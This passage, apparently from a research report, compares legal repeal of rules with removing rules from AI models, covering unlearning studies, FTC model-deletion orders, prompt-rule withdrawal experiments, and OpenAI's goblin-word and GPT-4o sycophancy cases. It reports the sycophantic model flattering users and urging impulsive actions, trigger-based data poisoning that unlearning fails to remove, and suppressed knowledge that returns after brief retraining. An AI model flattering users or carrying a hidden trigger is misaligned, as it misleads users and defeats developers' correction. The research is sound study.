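The 164 profit examples changed how the charter model assigned crews much more than how it talked about the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed the model on the clauses, asked how it would pick a crew, and asked about situations outside the harbour, such as whether an order should go to the supplier that a fairness policy favours or to a cheaper one. The model answered almost exactly like the charter model trained only on ambiguous examples. These conversation tests had no control, so they can't be used to measure a residue, but a model that had never read about a fictional charter presumably couldn't recite it.

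After a developer withdraws a clause, asking the model about it would therefore be a poor test of whether the model still follows it. The developer may not mind if the model can recite the clause without applying it, as a lawyer can remember a repealed statute.

The charter's remaining influence on assignments also depended on price. The charter's crew usually cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter model kept choosing that crew as Baines and colleagues raised its price. After the 2% profit examples, it chose that crew far less often as the price rose. The residue of 9% is an average over the prices tested, so smaller price differences would probably have given a higher figure.

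Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments weakened the charter's effect on Gemma 4 26B, even without any conflicting examples. When the models answered without reasoning first, the charter model and the control differed by only 8 percentage points, and both usually chose the more profitable option. When the charter model reasoned first, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes using phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

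## Experiments that try to remove what was learned

A developer can also try to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. It is the closest technical counterpart to annulment because, in its strict form, it must produce a model that could have resulted from training without that data.

Privacy law prompted much of the early work. A company can delete a person's records on request, but a model trained on those records may have memorized parts of them.

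### Exact unlearning

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare two ways of producing a model: training it on some data and then making it unlearn that data, or never training it on that data. Training involves chance, so either way can produce many different models. *Exact unlearning* means that both ways produce the same models with the same probabilities.

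Nobody can verify exact unlearning by inspecting one set of weights, because two models trained on the same data can have different weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure, and the most convincing procedure is to retrain from scratch without the data.

Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted examples takes a lot of computation, so Bourtoule and colleagues limit how much of the training each example can affect. They split the data into *shards*, train a separate model on each shard, and combine the models' answers by vote. They add each shard to its model's training in slices and save the model's weights before every new slice.

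Suppose a company splits a million examples into 20 shards of 50,000, each with 50 slices of 1,000, and trains a separate model on each shard. Someone whose example is in slice 41 of one shard asks the company to remove it. The company goes back to the copy of that shard's model saved before slice 41 and repeats the last ten slices without the example. If training uses each slice once, this means retraining on 9,999 examples, about 1% of the 999,999 needed to retrain everything. The other 19 models stay the same because they weren't trained on the example.

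The savings shrink when there are several requests. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining would on one simple dataset, and 18 requests 2.45 times as fast on another. If requests are spread at random, 8 of them affect about 7 of the 20 shards and 18 affect about 12, which probably explains much of the difference. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task of classifying photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about 2 points.

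Sharding works better for removing a person's records than for removing a rule about behaviour. If a developer put every example of the rule in one shard, only one model in 20 would learn it, and the others would outvote that model. If the examples were spread over all the shards, the developer would have to retrain every model to remove the rule.

The slices seem more useful. A developer could train last on the clauses it is most likely to withdraw, much as Bourtoule and colleagues arrange data so that likely deletions require little retraining. The developer would still have to repeat all the training that followed the withdrawn clause, because each update to the weights builds on the earlier ones.

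### Approximate unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position*, a paper about how researchers use the word "unlearning", that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. A common weaker definition allows a small difference. Let X be the model after unlearning and Y the model retrained without the data, both of which depend on chance. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires:

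`Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ`

The same must hold with X and Y swapped. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. For example, S could contain every model that refuses more than 10% of questions about medicine doses. If retraining without the data produces such a model 20% of the time, and ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, then unlearning must produce one no more than about 23% of the time. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

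Few studies of language models compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. Yoon and colleagues criticize most studies for counting unlearning as successful when the model stops giving the right answers to a set of test questions. By that measure, a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score, while a model retrained without the data might do worse because it learned some of the answers from other sources. The TOFU benchmark includes a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers that used the benchmark omitted this comparison.

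Yoon and colleagues would use the term "machine unlearning" only for claims about matching a retrained model, and words such as "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. This seems sensible for the legal comparison too, since a developer that only trains its model to stop showing a behaviour hasn't shown that the model is as it would have been without the withdrawn clause.

### Removed or only hidden

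In the timeless version of the legal logic, a defeater could block a rule's conclusion while leaving the rule in the code. Similarly, a model may still contain a fact that it no longer outputs.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, then taught most of them back to the model and tested it on the rest. If the method had removed the facts, relearning some of them shouldn't help with the others, but if it had only taught the model to avoid such facts, relearning some might undo that habit and bring back the rest.

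The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. One unlearning method pushed the model away from the facts while training it on other text, another disturbed its internal activity when the topic came up, and a third trained it on wrong answers. With all three methods, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, as long as the facts came from pretraining and the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

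Facts learned through fine-tuning gave a different result. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth years, then applied the same methods to remove them. Two methods gave a recovery rate below 35%, but the one that disturbed internal activity still gave a high rate. They also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birth years, and it answered at most 31.2% of the test questions correctly, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

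With a recovery rate below 35%, the residue, as defined earlier, would therefore be at most about 6%, even if the original model had known every birthday. This result matters because developers teach much of a specification through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. But they tried only one dataset of this kind, and a birthday is much narrower than a habit of refusing.

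Deeb and Roger checked whether the low recovery rate meant only that the test had missed hidden facts by building a model in which the facts had to be present. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. So the test can find well-hidden facts, though they warn that it might miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model.

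In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) put models through up to 100 removal requests in a row and then briefly retrained them. The figures below are for Yi-6B and a method that trains the model to get worse at predicting the text to be forgotten. The two runs differ only in the step size used for each update.

| Step size | Accuracy on | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
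| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | text to forget | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Moderate | text to keep | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Large | text to forget | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Large | text to keep | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Unlearning with moderate steps seemed to ruin the model, but it recovered almost completely. Large steps did ruin it, removing the text along with everything else. Accuracy after unlearning was nearly the same in both cases, but the model's internal activity differed. By one measure, its distance from the original averaged about 12 with moderate steps and 133 with large ones.

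Some of the recovery here could be new learning, because the retraining used the same text the model was supposed to have forgotten, and there was no comparison model that had never seen that text. But new learning can't easily explain why accuracy on the text the model was supposed to keep also recovered, from 6.2% to 65.0%. That ability presumably survived the unlearning in some form.

Xu and colleagues also found one case of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without general collapse. A method that changes only the most influential weights reduced accuracy on the text to forget from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the text to keep fell by 14 points, and retraining on unrelated data is a weaker test than retraining on the forgotten text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text restored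 performance.

Recent surveys haven't overturned these findings. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most methods that use gradient updates, the ordinary way of training a model, in its weakest category, where the model stops producing the material but may still contain it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily mean better removal. It also lists later system updates among the unresolved problems, which would be a concern for a developer that revises its specification every few months.

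### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Training a model to imitate one that never learned an ability may not remove that ability, even when the imitation is nearly perfect. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on only the English. They then trained the first model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they later trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the control. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division and a control that had learned only addition and subtraction.

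This weakens the earlier test for annulment, which compared only the behaviour of a retrained model and a control. A model could pass that test and still relearn the old behaviour unusually quickly in the next round of training. A stricter test would train both models on the same few examples of the withdrawn behaviour and compare how fast they learn it.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the control, a process called *distillation*. This model later learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. So they tried a procedure that doesn't need the control. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trained a fresh model on its outputs. The fresh models relearned the removed ability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the control.

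In the logic's terms, the unlearning method adds a defeater, while distillation writes a new set of rules from the conclusions that still follow. Governatori and Rotolo rejected representing annulment as a flat list of conclusions because it lost the connections between rules and their effects. In distillation, that loss is useful because the old connections might bring the ability back.

The result also fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which traits passed much more easily between models with the same starting weights. But a fresh model copies whatever the old one still shows, so the quality of the first step matters. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, while another left it with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation worked less well with the first teacher.

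Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO that takes less. It partly scrambles the weights of the unlearned model with random noise and then repairs the damage by distillation. Adding more noise makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from language and arithmetic tasks, and the language model had only 100 million weights.

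### Filtering the data first

A developer can avoid having to remove material by never training on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on hazardous biology. They used a public set of harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a second model, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The list is a little like the dependence set, which also includes anything that might be affected. The second model then restores documents that only looked related.

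Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted further training on the topic for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use information about the topic when it was in their input.

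Filtering training data corresponds to never enacting a norm, so there is nothing to annul or abrogate. When a clause has been withdrawn, filtering can help only the next model trained from scratch, for example by excluding conversations in which the old model followed the clause.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes dealt with the effects of improper data by requiring a company to delete the whole model. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, in January 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The proposed order required Everalbum to delete those people's photos and the models and algorithms it had developed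 with users' uploads.

The law firm Weil (2021) pointed out that earlier orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data. The difference between those orders and the Everalbum order is close to the difference between abrogation and annulment. Deleting only the data stops a company from using it again but lets it keep the past benefit, while the Everalbum order also took away the benefit. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

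In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms Made with Data* (2022) describes the allegation that WW's health app, Kurbo, had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent.

A more recent deletion followed a March 2026 FTC settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group. OkCupid had given about three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the face recognition models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused the company of wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026), the order bans OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting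 how they collect and disclose data.

The FTC may use the remedy less often in future. Law360 reported that, on the day of that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option.

Deleting a model avoids the difficulty of tracing what came from which photo, but it removes more than annulment would. If the model was trained on both proper and improper photos, deletion removes what it learned from the proper ones too, as if the woman in the council house had also lost the parking permit she held because of her job. Exact unlearning would let the company keep a model trained on the proper photos. The orders also concern data that companies allegedly had no right to use, but a developer that withdraws a clause was usually entitled to train on it at the time, so there is less reason to demand that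 every effect disappear.

### From facts to rules of behaviour

Most of these experiments remove facts or skills. A withdrawn rule of behaviour is likely to be harder to remove, partly because the relevant training data is harder to identify. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that choosing the data is already difficult for songs and books. Selecting training text by matching words or exact passages often suppressed the material only weakly. Searching for a rule's wording could miss relevant examples, because a response that gently avoids a medical question may share no wording with the clause that produced it.

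Other training may also support the rule. A model might refuse dose questions because of a general lesson about caution, or because the pretraining text contains many cautious doctors. Yoon and colleagues hold that correct unlearning should leave such answers unchanged. The developer then has to decide whether to remove the clause's influence or to stop the refusals. Stopping the refusals would require new examples of good answers.

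Unlearning also has to cover effects beyond the removed examples, which Yoon and colleagues call *derived capabilities*. These include skills, habits of style and tool use. If a model became better at mathematics by training on solutions it had no right to use, refusing to repeat those solutions wouldn't undo the improvement. Under their definition, unlearning must also remove the improvement, unless the retrained model has it too.

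Data poisoning probably comes closest to a behavioural rule. An attacker adds examples that teach a model to respond in a certain way whenever a trigger appears, so the lesson has a condition and a consequence, like a norm. Yoon and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which Pawelczyk and colleagues applied unlearning methods to the poisoned examples. The methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. This is discouraging because the researchers knew exactly which examples had taught the behaviour, and a developer withdrawing a clause often would not.

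Software libraries regularly replace old commands with new ones, but a model trained on years of code may keep writing the old ones. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies eight unlearning methods to this problem. One trains the model in reverse on code that uses the old command, while another gives it pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Like a repealed rule, the old command was correct when the model learned it. But it is easier to handle than a clause about caution, because the command appears by name wherever code uses it.

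## Experiments with rules kept in prompts and memory

A developer can also give a model a rule as text in its input, without changing its weights. Companies do this with a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and users do it whenever they ask for shorter answers. Withdrawing such a rule doesn't require retraining, because somebody can delete the text or tell the model to ignore it. Deletion works well when the model starts afresh, but withdrawal is less reliable when the input still includes a conversation or notes from when the rule applied.

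### Deleting a line from an instruction file

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Programmers who use them often write *Agent Skills*, which are files of instructions on how a project works, such as which command to run before finishing. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when people revise these files.

Wang and colleagues collected the histories of 3,159 Skills and picked out lines that a maintainer had added or deleted and that named a specific command, file or identifier. For each line, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. They gave models this request with either the version of the Skill with the rule or the version without it. A program then checked whether the answer contained the right command or name.

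Across 16 open models, adding a rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested deletions using 245 requests and eight models. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points on each model, about three quarters of the effect of adding one.

How far compliance dropped depended on why the maintainer had deleted the line. Deleting a duplicate lowered compliance by only 12 points, while deleting a rule that the maintainer had replaced with another lowered it by 58. The samples were small, with 27 duplicates and 24 replaced rules, but the difference makes sense because a duplicated rule is still stated elsewhere.

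A revision usually changes many lines, so Wang and colleagues ran controls on four of the smaller models, using rules that a revision had added. Inserting only the rule's line into the old version produced about two thirds of the full effect, and removing only that line from the new version lowered compliance by about 21 points. Unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. Because the checking program counts an answer as compliant even if it merely repeats a name from the file, they also compared the rule with a sentence that named the command without telling the agent to use it. The rule raised compliance by 15 points more than that sentence did.

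Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to check that they want the agent to stop following a rule before deleting it, "since deletions are followed too". But in the deletion test, every answer started afresh, so a model that read the shortened file had never worked under the deleted rule. It was nearly equivalent to a control model that had never seen the rule. The test therefore gives little evidence about an agent that has followed a rule for weeks and kept notes. It also under-represents prohibitions and conditional rules, which are harder for a program to check.

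### Withdrawing a rule during a conversation

In a conversation, the old rule usually stays in the text. If a user asks for answers without commas and later says commas are fine, the model reads both messages every time it answers. This resembles the timeless version of annulment that blocked a rule with a defeater but left the rule in the code.

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in scripted conversations where a user added, changed and withdrew rules about format, such as a word limit or a closing phrase. A response *relapses* if it follows a rule that the user has withdrawn. Because a response can satisfy a rule by accident, Varshney and Yadav counted only rules that the model satisfied less than 5% of the time when nobody had asked for them.

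Before any special training, the model followed 9% to 13% of withdrawn rules at each turn, with no trend over the conversation. This is above the accidental rate, so the withdrawn rules still had some effect, which counts as failed repeal in the terms used earlier.

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to list the active and withdrawn rules before each answer. They first trained it on examples of correct lists with matching answers, then on its own attempts, keeping only those in which the list was correct and the answer followed every active rule and none of the withdrawn rules they counted. The model wrote exactly the right list 92% of the time on the kinds of rule used in training, but it also relapsed about twice as often as before.

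| Llama-3.1-8B | Relapse, kinds of rule used in training | Relapse, test that includes new kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| After training to track the rules | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| After a further stage against relapse | 4.2% | 9.4% |

A model can do this because writing the list and writing the answer are separate tasks, and nothing forces the answer to fit the list. The training examples gave the model answers to imitate but never a relapse marked as wrong. They also taught it to follow stated rules more reliably, and a withdrawn rule is still stated earlier in the conversation. Training on single requests with no withdrawals also raised relapse, from 13.0% to 16.4%, which supports this explanation.

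For the further stage, Varshney and Yadav made 931 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same conversation. In most pairs, one answer relapsed and the other didn't, and they trained the model to prefer the second. The lists became no more accurate, so the improvement came from the model acting on them better. Training on pairs that concerned only active rules raised relapse to 28.4%.

The pattern was weaker in Qwen 2.5 7B. Training to track the rules left its relapse rate about the same (23.0% before and 22.0% after), but the further stage reduced it to 14.4%. Training also lowered the Llama model's score on a standard test of following instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%.

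Relapse seems to be much rarer in stronger models. In the coding conversations of *Dead text or binding clause?*, a small model's relapse rate rose from 1.1% when the user had set two extra requirements to 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models never relapsed in about 600 responses each. These conversations contained only the user's messages, so the withdrawn rule's presence in the conversation was enough to cause relapse, even though the small model had written nothing under that rule.

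The most effective remedy was to delete that sentence. When software compiled the rules still in force into a new specification and gave the model only that, there were no relapses in 2,968 responses. However, more of the code came out in an unusable format, 6.0% compared with 0.2% in one comparison.

Reminding a model that a rule no longer applies has had mixed results. In the coding conversations, a one-sentence note reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. But when Varshney and Yadav put the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading before every user message, relapse in the original Llama model rose from 13.0% to 38.0%. Repeating a rule that often may keep bringing it back to the model's attention.

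Even when a model obeys a withdrawal, its output can reveal that something was withdrawn. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6, on drafting documents from which the user withdrew an item. Only 3.1% of the resulting documents kept the item in their content, but about half of all the documents mentioned the edit, for example in a note that a particular detail had been removed. In a matched comparison, 64.6% of the documents mentioned a removal or exclusion when the user had first asked for the item, compared with 35.6% when the user had excluded it from the start. The final requirements were the same in both cases, so the 29-point difference is due to the earlier request.

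### Restoring a self-description but keeping the memory

Some agents keep notes between conversations. An instruction can then affect later behaviour through notes the agent made while the instruction applied, even if the instruction is no longer in the prompt.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. Tallam compared four conditions on five workplace tasks, such as deciding what to do about an odd payment request. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how decisive they were and how well they matched the agent's current self-description.

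| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | original | none | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | edited | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | edited | built up under the edited version | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | original, restored | kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the original text did not return the agent to its original behaviour. Tallam's measure of what remained, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 68%, has the same form as the residue defined earlier.

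This is a small preliminary experiment with one model family and five tasks, and a model did the scoring. The result may also have another explanation. To build up the memory, Tallam sent the agent messages from users who said, for example, that their team hated long analysis and valued speed, and the agent decided whether to store them. After the original description was back, the agent may have been doing what these users had asked for. Their requests would then be independent support for the decisive style, not residue of the edited description.

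A better control would send the same messages to an agent that had the original description all along. If its answers also scored 5.4, the edited description would have had no lasting effect on this measure. If they scored 2.0, the edited description would probably have affected what the agent stored.

Tallam ran a second test on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without a model as judge. It measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control's answer. After Tallam restored the original description, the answers were on average about 80% as far from the control as they had been with the edited description and the memory. But this memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers written in advance, so the edited description hadn't shaped it. The distance also doesn't show whether the answers remained more decisive or had changed in some other way. Tallam accepts that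 the test doesn't establish that memory was the cause.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the content of the history matters. It describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 whose system prompt gave it the identity of "Paul". Because of a fault, the agent's software supplied this prompt only at the start of a session but kept the conversation in later turns.

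Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with different histories. When the history was a conversation with a person and contained many details about Paul, the agent never spoke of Paul as somebody else in 20 tests. When the history was a single automated status check, the agent malfunctioned in all ten sessions and treated Paul as somebody else in eight of them. Restoring the deleted text fixed the problem in ten out of ten sessions. A persona is broader than a rule, but the experiment shows that the same deletion can have quite different results depending on what else the model reads.

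### Deleting what came from the text

A developer who wants something closer to annulment could also delete the notes that depended on the withdrawn text. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such notes remain, using facts rather than rules. They gave an agent a secret code, let its memory system produce a summary that included the code, and deleted the original message. When they asked for the code, Qwen 2.5 7B gave it in about two thirds of cases. An otherwise identical agent that had not received the code never gave it.

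Saleh and colleagues then removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, after which they recovered no codes. This is similar to tracing the dependence set of an annulled rule and keeping whatever has other support. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly defines deletion in conversations to cover all messages derived from the deleted content.

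The procedure worked because the memory system had a complete record of which messages each summary came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that systems that condense their notes may already have destroyed this information. Ordinary revisions can also fail to reach an agent's memory. According to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), when a user revised values, a personal agent called Hermes kept the outdated ones in 27% to 47% of cases.

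### Why weights may behave differently

The studies by Wang and colleagues, Varshney and Yadav, and Tallam together suggest that deleting a rule's text largely ends the rule for a model that starts afresh, but that conversations, notes and trained habits can preserve its effects. This is a little like conclusion persistence, where a conclusion can outlast the rule behind it. When a rule is kept as text, a developer can often choose how much of its effect persists. Starting a new session with an empty memory comes close to annulment, while deleting the rule but keeping the notes is closer to abrogation.

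A developer who retrains a model has no such choice, because the weights don't store the rule separately from the habits that training on it produced. None of these experiments tried to remove a particular rule from the weights. Varshney and Yadav did change the weights, but to teach the model how to handle withdrawals in general. Comparisons are also much easier when the rule is kept in text, because a new session can serve as a control that was never exposed to the rule. A control for a rule trained into the weights requires training another model.

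Starting a new session also leaves the weights unchanged. If a developer has trained a model on a rule that is also in the system prompt, deleting the rule from the prompt may change the model's behavior very little. A prompt can also suppress a trained habit. For example, an instruction might stop a model from using certain creature words it had learned to overuse, and deleting the instruction could bring the habit back.

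## Records from deployed models

The creature words come from a real case. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company withdrew the instruction that had encouraged this, but its next model used the words even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause, but people outside the company can't check the rewards and training data it describes.

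### How the creature words spread

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

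GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, used the words even more often. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The personality worked through a system prompt that told the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI quotes doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

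OpenAI suspected that its training was amplifying the habit. During reinforcement learning, one of the rewards encouraged the Nerdy style. The company compared responses to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with those words higher. The figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. So the company tracked both kinds of response during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt. This is good evidence, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have served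 as a control, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

The habit could also pass to later models through data that earlier models wrote. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some rewarded responses contain the tic, and those responses become fine-tuning examples. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics.

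OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### The case as a chain of rules

The same events can be described as a chain, each producing the next, as in the council house example. This reading is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't describe the case in legal terms.

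| Link | Its effect | OpenAI's response | Closest legal operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nerdy personality | Asked for a playful style | Retired it | Abrogation |
| Reward for that style | Favoured creature words | Removed it from training | Abrogation |
| Habit in GPT-5.4 | Creature words even without the prompt | No reported change to the weights | Effect left standing |
| Model-written examples | Could teach the words to a successor | Filtered training data | Removal of dependent effects |
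| Habit in GPT-5.5 | Creature words without the personality | Added an instruction in Codex | Defeater |

Retiring the personality resembles abrogation because it stopped new uses of the prompt but left the habit in the weights. Mentions could have fallen without any change in the model. If the responses that had used Nerdy mentioned goblins only as often as other responses, total mentions would drop by about two thirds. The remaining third would come from the part of the habit that no longer depended on the prompt.

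GPT-5.5's habit could be an effect that outlived the personality, inherited through old examples, but the model may also have learned it directly from the reward. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, and the company gives no date for removing the reward, so the reward may still have been active during some of that training.

For the same reason, GPT-5.5 isn't a fair test of whether OpenAI's repairs work. That would require a model trained entirely after the company removed the reward and filtered the data. OpenAI published its account in April 2026, before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the account has no figures for any later model.

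The filtering comes closer to annulment because it is meant to remove what the reward had produced. But searching for words is a crude way to find what depended on the reward. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. An answer about pond life, for example, should mention frogs regardless of the Nerdy training. These uses have independent support, like the parking permit in the council house example.

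A question about folklore likewise supports using the word "goblin". If the filter removed every example with that word, a later model might mention goblins less often than one that had never trained on the Nerdy reward, which would be a negative residue. OpenAI said it aimed only to stop goblins from appearing too often or in unsuitable places. The filter could also miss part of the habit, because deleting examples that contain creature words leaves other examples of the same playful style. The experiments on subliminal learning also suggest that a trait can pass through data that never mentions it.

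It was too late to repair GPT-5.5's training, so OpenAI added an instruction against the creature words to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction blocks the habit without removing it, much as a defeater blocks a rule's conclusion. For users who want the creatures back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. OpenAI gives no rates with and without the instruction, so the strength of the underlying habit is unknown. The day before OpenAI explained the habit, Ethan Mollick guessed from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

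This case differs from a revised specification because Nerdy was an instruction in a product, not a clause of the published Model Spec. OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the model and leaves out product features such as custom instructions and memory. However, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed that personalization in its own consumer products should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest level of authority in the document. A playful tone was well within that limit.

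OpenAI had written a norm about playfulness, but the reward unintentionally taught its models to talk about goblins. A developer that reviewed only the text of its rules would have found no rule about creatures to withdraw.

### Restoring an earlier model

A year earlier, OpenAI had removed an unwanted trait differently, by withdrawing a whole update. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

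The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

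OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Within two days, OpenAI used two of the operations from the legal logic. The new system prompt acted as a defeater while the updated weights stayed in use. OpenAI then rolled back to weights that the update had never touched. This seems to be the closest a deployed model has come to annulment. The restored model was also the control that had never received the update, so its weights necessarily held no residue, and nobody had to work out which parts of the model the thumbs-up reward had changed.

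This was possible because OpenAI still had the earlier weights and the update was only a few days old. The creature words had built up over several generations of models. Going back to a model from before GPT-5.1 might have removed them, but OpenAI would have lost all the improvements it had made since then.

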